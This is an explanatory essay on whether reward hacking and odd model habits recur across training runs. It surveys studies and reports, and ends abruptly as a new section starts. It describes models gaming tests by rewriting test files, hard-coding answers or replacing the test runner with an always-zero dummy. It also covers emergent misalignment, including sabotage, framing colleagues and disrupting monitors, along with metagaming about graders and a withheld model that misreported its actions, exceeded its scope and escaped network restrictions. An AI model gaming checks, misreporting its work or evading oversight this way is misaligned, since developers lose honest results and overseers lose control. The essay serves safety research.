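When a model learns to cheat during training, the developer needs to know whether the recipe usually produces cheating or this run was unlucky. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same recipe with ten seeds and recorded how each run ended. Each run used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on 574 short programming problems. Each prompt showed one test, and hidden tests checked whether the program worked on other inputs. A program earned a reward of 1 for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. It could therefore earn nearly full reward by returning the answer to the visible test without solving the problem.

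After 120 steps, Jiang and colleagues tested each model on 60 new problems.

| Label | Runs | Passed the visible test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 90% to 100% | 1.7% |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| "Alive and honest" | 1 | 8.3% | 0% |

A run counted as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems, and as hacking if its two pass rates differed by more than 30 percentage points. The seven hacking runs were far above that threshold, so a slightly different cut-off would not change their label. The honest label is much less secure, because the run that received it passed the visible test on five problems, solved none of them, and would have counted as collapsed with three fewer passes. Jiang and colleagues warn that the label does not mean the model was honest. None of the ten runs learned to solve the problems.

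The length penalty may have made hacking more likely than its size suggests. Suppose four of a problem's eight rollouts are correct programs of 300 characters and the other four are 50-character programs that return a hard-coded answer. All eight pass the visible test, but the length penalty leaves the correct programs with a reward of 0.991 and the hard-coded ones with 0.9985. If the recipe divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the correct programs get an advantage of −1 and the hard-coded ones +1. Training suppresses the correct programs as strongly as it would normally suppress wrong ones. Without the division, the theoretical optimum at the recipe's β of 0.1 would raise the ratio of hard-coded to correct programs by only about 8%. The hacking rate is therefore specific to this reward and this version of GRPO, and a small change to either could alter it.

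### What seven hacks in ten runs can support

If a reward hack appears in seven of ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small counts, puts the recipe's true hacking rate between about 40% and 89%. If the observed share stayed at 70%, 20 runs would narrow the interval to 48% to 85%, and 100 runs to 60% to 78%.

If none of three runs produces a hack, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same calculation as for training failures. A developer could therefore train three models that don't hack using a recipe that leads to hacking in most runs.

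Small counts also make it hard to show that a fix works. If a developer changes the reward and the number of hacking runs falls from seven in ten to three in ten, Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives p ≈ 0.18. Two hacking runs after the change would give p ≈ 0.07, and one would give p ≈ 0.02, so the drop is significant at the 5% level only if at most one of the ten runs still hacks.

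To forecast a single new run, a developer can start from the assumption that every hacking rate is equally plausible. After k hacks in n runs,

chance that the next run hacks = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

If seven of ten runs produce the hack, the estimated chance that the next run will too is 67%. One hack in one run gives the same estimate, but the underlying rate is much less certain, with a 95% range of 16% to 99% instead of 39% to 89%. The starting assumption affects the estimate a great deal after one run and much less after ten.

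Two mistakes can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The first is counting rollouts instead of runs. A single run may contain 100,000 examples of cheating, but they all follow from the same early updates, so they are weak evidence of what would happen with another seed. The second is counting the run in which the developer first noticed the hack. If the developer then repeats the recipe three times and the hack appears in one of those runs, the fair estimate is one in three. Including the original run would give two in four, but that run is in the sample only because the hack appeared in it.

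### Why some runs hack and others don't

The starting model has a large effect on whether a reward hack appears again. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle split across two code files. One file contained numbers and a target, and the model had to add an expression that used each number once to reach the target. The other contained the test. The model could edit both files, so it could pass the test by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. The reward was mostly for passing the test, with a small part for formatting, and a separate check recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

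Of eight instruction-tuned models trained directly with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle. This two-in-eight share doesn't measure how often any one model would hack across runs, and a model that didn't hack might do so with another seed.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the honest models supervised training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these passed by cheating. After this training, the models still hardly ever cheated. During GRPO, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat often, and both cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Two smaller models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

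Fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to change the outcome for some models, but not for Llama3.1-8B, which might have behaved differently with another seed. A low rate of cheating just before reinforcement learning did not predict a low rate afterwards.

The share of cheating examples in the supervised data also affected later hacking. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest solutions with cheating ones. Models given more cheating examples generally started hacking earlier. Llama3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three shares, but Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger two.

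A model that can find hacks when asked may still rarely use them unprompted. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes many attempts to make Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights learn hacks through reinforcement learning. The models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. A test that asks a starting model to find hacks would have rated the two about equal.

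### How long a hack takes to appear

A run that shows no reward hacking may have stopped before the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards from a language model that judges responses against a written rubric. They deliberately built flaws into the reward to see when training began to exploit them. Each response received the judge's ordinary score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

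The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two tasks, instruction following and health questions, with one flaw per run. The table gives the step at which hacking began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
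|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Phrases of blessing | not given | Not observed |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | A particular format | not given | Not observed |

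Three of the eight runs would have counted as hacking if training had stopped at step 120, four at step 400, and six at step 500. A hacking rate therefore needs to be stated with a training length. Jiang and colleagues' rate of seven in ten is for step 120, and longer training might have raised or lowered it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in timing to how well each feature fits the real task. If a feature is more common in successful responses, training reinforces it even before the bonus has much effect. Suppose 10% of unsuccessful responses contain the feature. An odds ratio of 1.09 means that about 10.8% of successful ones do, while a ratio of 0.53 means only 5.6% do. In the second case, learning the task makes the feature less common, which counteracts the bonus.

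The pattern is clear but comes from only six runs, and the features also differ in how often the model produced them at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare for the model to find in the time available. If so, the model might have found them with another seed.

Each combination of task and feature seems to have had one main run, so the table doesn't show how much the step at which hacking starts varies between seeds. Wang and colleagues give a range for each step, such as 301 to 443 for the format on instructions, but it comes from using different thresholds for what counts as hacking. In some further runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, features with lower odds ratios still took longer to appear, which makes it less likely that the order was luck.

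Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. The exception was the format feature on instructions, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, regardless of bonus size. When told to write in that format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A developer who compares runs soon after a hack appears may therefore see large differences in hacking rates that reflect only when hacking began in each run and how hard the hack is to carry out.

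*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid-based safety tests for language models and found that reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures. It concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of training capable models on flawed rewards and does not depend on particular training choices. The incentive does make hacking possible in every run, because any flaw that earns more reward than doing the task as intended remains available. But it does not make hacking equally likely in every run. Experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues show that the same kind of incentive can produce near-total hacking or none, depending on the model, its earlier training and the length of the run.

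### Whether the next run would learn the same hack

Two runs can both hack in different ways. Khalifa and colleagues compared the cheating of two models from their puzzle experiment.

| Model | Training | Hacking rate | How it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GRPO only | 60.7% | Changed the target in every case |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised training, then GRPO | 96.3% | Rewrote the test in every case |

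They conclude that supervised training influences the form of the hack as well as its frequency. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison alone can't establish this. The supervised data makes their conclusion more plausible, because o4-mini's cheating included rewriting the test, the same hack that the 7-billion-weight model learned.

How to prevent a recurrence depends on the form of the hack. Making the test file read-only would stop the larger model's hack but not the smaller one's. A developer who blocks the hack seen in one run and then trains again may get a different hack, so it helps to record how many runs hacked and how many used the same method.

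Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, also found that models favour different hacks in the same environment. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 on many coding tasks with flawed tests. In one set of tasks, GPT-OSS most often overwrote the tests or read the expected answers from a file, while Kimi most often hard-coded the expected answers.

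Yudelson and Ivanov had designed the tasks so that no single hack would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. All the tests ran as commands that reported success with an exit code of zero, and the models learned to replace the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always returned zero. Two different models found the same unplanned trick, which suggests that another run might well find it too. It did not become the main hack in either model, although Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training.

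### Hacks that come from a reward model

In RLHF, retraining the reward model between runs can also change which hacks get high rewards. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained with different seeds. The models performed about equally well on data like their training data, but they could give very different rewards to responses from a policy trained to score highly. The seed used in the reward model's pretraining strongly influenced these differences, which carried over to the policies.

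Optimisation exposes such disagreements. Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average about 2.5 points above the mean, half from quality and half from error. A second reward model with unrelated errors would score the same response only about 1.25 points above the mean on average. Eisenstein and colleagues found this effect even when they only selected from sampled responses, without training the policy.

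Averaging several reward models helps because their unrelated errors partly cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a longer paper by the same group, found that such ensembles did better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. However, some hacks survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes. In the example above, if half of each model's error variance were common to all of them, averaging would not remove that half.

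These results suggest a way to judge how widely a hack is likely to recur. If it disappears when the developer retrains the reward model from the same pretrained network, it probably came from chance in the reward model's fine-tuning. If it persists after that retraining but disappears with a reward model from another pretraining run, it more likely came from the pretrained network. A hack that persists through both changes probably exploits an error in the human rankings or one that most reward models share, and developers should expect it in future runs. Each comparison needs several policy runs, because a single run may miss a hack that the reward model would still reward.

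### Whether hacking spreads into other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests would be more dangerous if this also made it deceptive or hostile in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For this to happen in a new run, the model has to learn the hack, and learning it has to cause the broader misbehavior. If 70% of runs learn the hack and half of those become misaligned as a result, 35% of all runs will end up misaligned in this way.

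The strongest evidence for spreading comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained Claude models on coding tasks from the company's real training programme. They first gave the models information about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents (invented articles and blog posts added to the training data). According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models that learned to hack became strongly and consistently misaligned on every test. Some sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people or pretended to share their developers' aims.

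In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on competitive programming problems that allowed three known hacks. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. When the models learned about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did with either seed.

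The table shows how the four Olmo runs with synthetic documents then behaved. The average covers six tests of misalignment, including the two shown.

| Run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

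Yudelson and Ivanov describe these results as having high variance across seeds, which is true of the first test. The two 7B runs differ there by 26 points, nearly four standard errors if each percentage comes from 100 responses, as seems likely from the whole numbers. But the choice of model affected the average more than the seed did. The two models differ by about 5.4 points, while the seeds differ by only 2.8 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one. The average also mostly measures one behaviour, framing a colleague, which accounts for 84% of the first run's score.

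Not all of this misbehaviour came from hacking. Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. The 32B model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for the 7B model is weaker, because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. The synthetic documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. A high misalignment score after a hacking run is therefore weak evidence that hacking caused the misalignment, unless there are controls for both the documents and the reinforcement learning.

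Golechha and colleagues mostly picked a checkpoint by hand just after hacking peaked. In several long runs, the reward later collapsed to nearly zero and the model learned to hack again. Two seeds tested at the same step could therefore give different results only because they hack at different times.

Yudelson and Ivanov told their two models nothing about hacks before or during training. Both learned to hack reliably and also cheated more often in some unfamiliar environments, such as a chess task where they could cheat against a strong program. But both scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training.

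They also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt, partway through training, that called reward hacking evil and forbade it. The hacking rate fell briefly, then recovered as training continued to reward cheating. The model's scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed, even though learning to ignore such a warning might be expected to make a model more disobedient in general.

### What could explain the disagreement

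The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Claude | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B |
| Prior information about hacks | Documents or prompt | Documents, prompt or both | None |
| Tasks | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Programming problems with three hacks | Varied coding tasks with many hacks |
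| Wider misalignment | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |

Prior information is the most visible difference. Documents about reward hacking might teach a model to treat it as a single, disreputable kind of behaviour. Learning to hack could then strengthen other traits the model associates with it. A model that finds hacks by itself may learn them only as useful coding tricks. Documents aren't necessary, though, because Anthropic's models also became misaligned when the information came from a prompt, as did some of Golechha and colleagues' models, to a lesser degree. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a prompt may have the same effect as the documents.

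The variety of hacks could also matter. A model that can use the same few hacks everywhere might treat cheating as part of its character, while one that needs many different hacks might learn a separate trick for each situation. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's experiment, since they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's.

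They consider the choice of model a less likely main cause, because GPT-OSS and Kimi both became misaligned after supervised training on insecure code. But that result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would also make them misaligned. GPT-OSS 120B is the only model that both open experiments used, and their results for it mostly agree. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, it became only slightly more misaligned when the prompt described the hacks, didn't learn to hack from the documents alone, and became less misaligned when they combined the two. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two teams could therefore come from the Olmo models.

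The KL penalty is another possible explanation. In two comparisons, Golechha and colleagues found that a higher penalty led models to hack more often without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they suspect that this weakens the spread to other behaviour. They did not repeat the comparisons with more seeds. Yudelson and Ivanov didn't use a KL penalty, so it can't explain their result by itself.

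Published results may also overstate how often hacking spreads, because failed attempts to produce it can go unreported. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several teams had tried and failed to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack, and had not published the results. Nobody can check that claim without the unpublished experiments.

Yudelson and Ivanov also say they may have trained too briefly or with too few seeds. To tell the explanations apart, a team could train GPT-OSS 120B and an Olmo model on both sets of tasks, with and without the synthetic documents. Each combination would also have a control in which the hacks don't work. Two seeds per combination would be too few. If hacking spread in half of the runs that learned it, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no spread in two such runs, but only a 3% chance in five.

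## Tracing an odd habit of a released assistant to its cause

If a new release of a commercial assistant has a quirk that the previous one lacked, the quirk alone isn't evidence of run-to-run variation. Controlled repeats like the ten runs in *HackTrace* change only the seed, but successive releases can also differ in their data, rewards and base model, and any of these differences could have caused the quirk.

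*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI lists alignment improvements throughout training, from the pretraining data mix to the grading in reinforcement learning. The two percentages can't show how much each change contributed, or whether another run of the same recipe would also have scored 0%.

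A quirk that users complain about is one of many changes between releases, and they notice it because it is unusually visible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. False claims about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18.

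Rates also change while a release is in use. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a single release than between neighbouring releases, although the largest changes occurred between releases. Users bring different questions from week to week, and OpenAI sometimes updates the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. To hold the questions fixed, the team cuts off each old conversation after a user message and has the new model write the next response.

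### Rival causes and the check for each

| Possible cause | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one run | Some repeats of the same recipe have the habit and others don't | Repeat the training with new seeds |
| A skewed reward | Responses with the habit score higher than other responses to the same prompt | Compare the scores of logged rollouts, then retrain without that reward |
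| Reused model outputs | The supervised or preference data already contain the habit | Search the data, then retrain on a filtered version |
| The system prompt | The habit is common under certain instructions and fades without them | Run the same weights with and without the instructions |
| The base model | The habit is present before post-training and in other models from the same base | Sample the base model and every saved checkpoint |

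Checking the system prompt takes the least effort because it requires no training. Sampling old checkpoints and searching the training data also take fairly little effort for the developer, but outsiders usually can't do either. Testing whether the habit arose by chance requires repeating at least part of the training.

Several causes can contribute to the same habit. A base model might supply an odd phrase, a reward might make it common, and training on the model's outputs might carry it into the next release. If removing one cause gets rid of the habit, that cause was necessary, but the others may have been necessary too. Chance can also matter when a reward only slightly favors a habit, because the habit may take hold only in runs that happen to sample it often early on.

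### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated a harmless quirk with several of these checks. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI adds that the habit may have started earlier.

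The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and for one called Nerdy, OpenAI used a system prompt to instruct the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

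OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. The concentration could have come from training, but it could also have come from the prompt, which asked for playful language, or from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. The prompt can't explain all the mentions, because a third of them came from responses without it.

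OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other rollouts for the same task. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score rollouts containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the team examined.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the preference. The smallest count that fits the reported figure is 16 out of 21 datasets, and if the reward had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This evidence is stronger because the pattern in user traffic had already pointed to Nerdy. It would be weak if OpenAI had instead searched through dozens of rewards for one that favored goblins.

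The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the responses raised the reward. Rollouts with goblins may have been more playful, and the playfulness may have raised their scores rather than the goblins. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same responses and scoring them again would separate the two explanations. Either way, training would have made goblins more common, because it reinforces every token of a high-scoring response.

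**Spread to other prompts.** OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without that prompt. To find out why, the team measured how often the model mentioned goblins throughout training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A general increase in the word's logit would produce this pattern. Suppose "goblin" has a probability of 1% at some point in a Nerdy response and 0.01% at the same point in an ordinary one. Adding 0.69 to its logit in both contexts doubles both probabilities, to about 2% and 0.02%. Most of the additional uses would still appear under the Nerdy prompt, even though the relative increase is the same in both contexts. A network that shares its weights across all prompts can easily learn such a change, and the Nerdy reward would not have discouraged it, because that reward was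 never applied to ordinary responses.

OpenAI also searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search turned up other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### How the habit outlived its reward

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. If its other responses stayed the same, the figures above imply that mentions of goblins fell by about two-thirds. That part of the habit depended on the personality's prompt, since OpenAI could withdraw the prompt without retraining the model.

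GPT-5.5 then mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. When employees saw the habit in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company added an instruction to suppress it. Measurements of the habit in Codex therefore reflect both the weights and this instruction. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, so users can compare the model's behavior with and without it.

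OpenAI attributes the habit's persistence to a feedback loop. A reward favours playful responses, some of which contain a verbal tic, so the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts for supervised training, so the next model starts with the tic.

Training the next model on reused outputs strengthens a habit if the developer is more likely to keep outputs that show it. Suppose 1% of rollouts mention goblins, and the developer keeps half of all rollouts but three-quarters of those with goblins, because they score higher. Goblins then appear in 1.5% of the training examples. Three rounds of this would raise the rate from 1% to about 3.4%, even if reinforcement learning added nothing further. If the developer picked rollouts at random instead, the rate would stay at about 1%.

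The published evidence doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data in GPT-5.5. OpenAI could separate them by training four versions of a smaller model, with and without the Nerdy reward and with and without the filtered data.

### Whether a second run would have learned it

The goblin habit appeared in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that something these releases shared kept producing it. If it had been an accident of sampling in one run, a new run with a new seed would usually have lost it. A quirk with a 10% chance of arising in any one release would arise independently in all three only once in 1,000 cases.

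However, the releases were not independent. OpenAI reused model outputs in supervised data, so a habit that began by chance in one run could have spread to later models. The habit's persistence is good evidence that its cause was systematic by the time of GPT-5.5, but weaker evidence about how it began.

The reward comparison is more informative about the habit's origin. A reward that favours creature words in most datasets will favour them in any run that samples them, and almost every long run would sample them. If a creature word appears in one rollout in 10,000, a run with a million rollouts contains about 100 examples. A second run with the same reward would therefore probably have learned to overuse creature words too.

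Which creature came to dominate may have been less predictable. If the reward was higher for whimsical animals in general, goblins and raccoons would have earned nearly the same reward. The toy experiments of Lochab and colleagues showed that a small early lead can then determine which option dominates. Another run might have produced a model that overused raccoons instead. Developers who repeat a run to look for a quirk should therefore search for related habits as well as the exact word.

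The developer could test this directly by starting several short runs from the same checkpoint, half with the Nerdy reward and half without it. If the habit appeared in every run with the reward and in none without it, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.10 with three runs of each kind and p ≈ 0.03 with four. Measuring how often each model uses the words, instead of just whether it has the habit, could give a clear answer with fewer runs.

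### Habits with less complete explanations

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Going back to the earlier model showed that the update was responsible, but not which of its changes caused the problem. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, since people often approve of flattering responses, and that incentive would be present with any random seed.

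Williams and colleagues report "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had carried out a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1. The rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. These rates come from about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations and 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, which suggests roughly 20 and 250 cases, so the increase is much larger than chance variation would explain.

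The habit has persisted through several releases, as the goblins did, so repeated bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The paper measures how often the habit occurs but doesn't investigate its cause, so a skewed reward and reused data both remain possible.

The same paper shows how much the surrounding software can affect how often a habit appears. The team replayed GPT-5.2 conversations with GPT-5.4 and predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, about a twentieth of GPT-5.4's later rate in ChatGPT. The team attributes most of the error to differences between the replay system and ChatGPT. An outsider who tests a released model through a different interface could therefore miss a habit that is common in the product, or wrongly conclude that a new version has lost it.

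OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety group, had noticed that the released version of the reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI examined saved checkpoints to find where this came from. Such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of responses on alignment tests during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, even though it included no alignment tasks.

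The model also reasoned increasingly about how its answers would be graded or monitored, even when the task didn't mention grading or monitoring. OpenAI calls this broader habit metagaming. The model developed its own vocabulary for it, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". These words were rare early in training but later became more common and more often referred to a grader or overseer outside the task. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred on a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

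Checkpoints from one run share a base model, so if the test prompts stay the same, a change between two checkpoints must have arisen in the training between them. Comparing them can't show whether the reward or chance caused the change, because they share the same history of sampled rollouts. OpenAI says more recent runs have also shown increased metagaming, which makes a systematic cause more likely for the general habit, but it doesn't say whether those runs produced the same words.

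Later training can hide where a habit began. The table compares how often o3 engaged in metagaming on three tests at the end of the capabilities stage and in the released model.

| Test | End of capabilities training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Recording measurements that exceed a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A quiz where a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

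The later stages left the habit almost unchanged on one test, nearly removed it on another and more than doubled it on the third. Someone with access only to the released model could have blamed the wrong stage. OpenAI warns that the fall to 2.7% may mean only that the model stopped writing such thoughts down.

A model that reasons about its grader may or may not act on that reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents that change what it believes about its grader. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of Python code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The grader gap is how much more often the model uses a style when the documents say the grader likes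 it than when they say the leadership does. If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

The design needs an opposing authority because a model that had only learned that a style was popular might use it to please the user. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured two reward-hacking models trained by Redwood Research. On one coding feature, Redwood's version of GPT-OSS 120B had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Its version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

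They then applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities run of o3. The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the model's preferences between other authorities stayed close to zero. This is stronger evidence than a count of odd words that the growth came from reinforcement learning, because the experimenters controlled the belief and observed its effect on behaviour. But all the o3 checkpoints came from one run, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary between seeds.

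### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer may also catch unwanted habits before release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but decided against it in late September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this was a different model from the one that had escaped its network restrictions during training on 20 September.

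Mint also reports a possible explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If training rewards finishing hard tasks, a rollout that exceeds its permissions may be the only one in its group to succeed, and GRPO would reinforce it very strongly. Every run of the recipe would have the same incentive. Neither article describes an experiment that tests this explanation, so the habit could still have come from an unlucky run.

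Results from related models don't settle the question. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) covers a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the next Astra model in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives that model's release date as 17 November.

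| Model | Compared with | Result that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its predecessor | More deceptive behaviour; problems staying within scope |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | More likely to stay within scope and to disclose its limitations |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work |

OpenAI compared the two GPT-6.1 models with different predecessors, so they could behave equally well and still seem to have moved in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra had never left its authorised target on the earlier scope test, so its successor could not improve there. Terra, the other GPT-6.1 model, replaced a model from the older GPT-5.6 generation.

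GPT-6.2 Astra's weakness in reporting obstacles loosely resembles the withheld model's failure to disclose its actions. If both models have the same problem, a shared reward or shared data would explain it better than two unlucky runs. However, OpenAI may have measured the two problems with different tests.

Withholding a model doesn't show which stage of its training was at fault. Suppose OpenAI had kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, repeated the later stages with a new recipe and got a well-behaved model. That would show that the problem can be avoided with that base model, but the base model could still have supplied a tendency that the new recipe suppressed. It also wouldn't show whether the new recipe had fixed the problem, because another run of the old recipe might have turned out well too.

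Answering that would require rerunning the old recipe from the same starting model. OpenAI's accounts of the goblins, calculator hacking and o3 don't include a full-scale rerun, and neither article on GPT-6.1 Astra mentions one. Rerunning only the reinforcement learning stage would take much less time than training a new model.

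## Judging what low variation would show about the AI minds likely to be built

If a developer reran the reinforcement learning stage of a released assistant many times and got nearly the same model each time, that would show that the assistant's habits weren't accidents of one run. It might also seem to support the much broader claim that the AI systems developers are likely to build occupy only a small part of the range of possible minds. If that were true, arguments about danger that start from the whole range would be much weaker.

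### The argument in four steps

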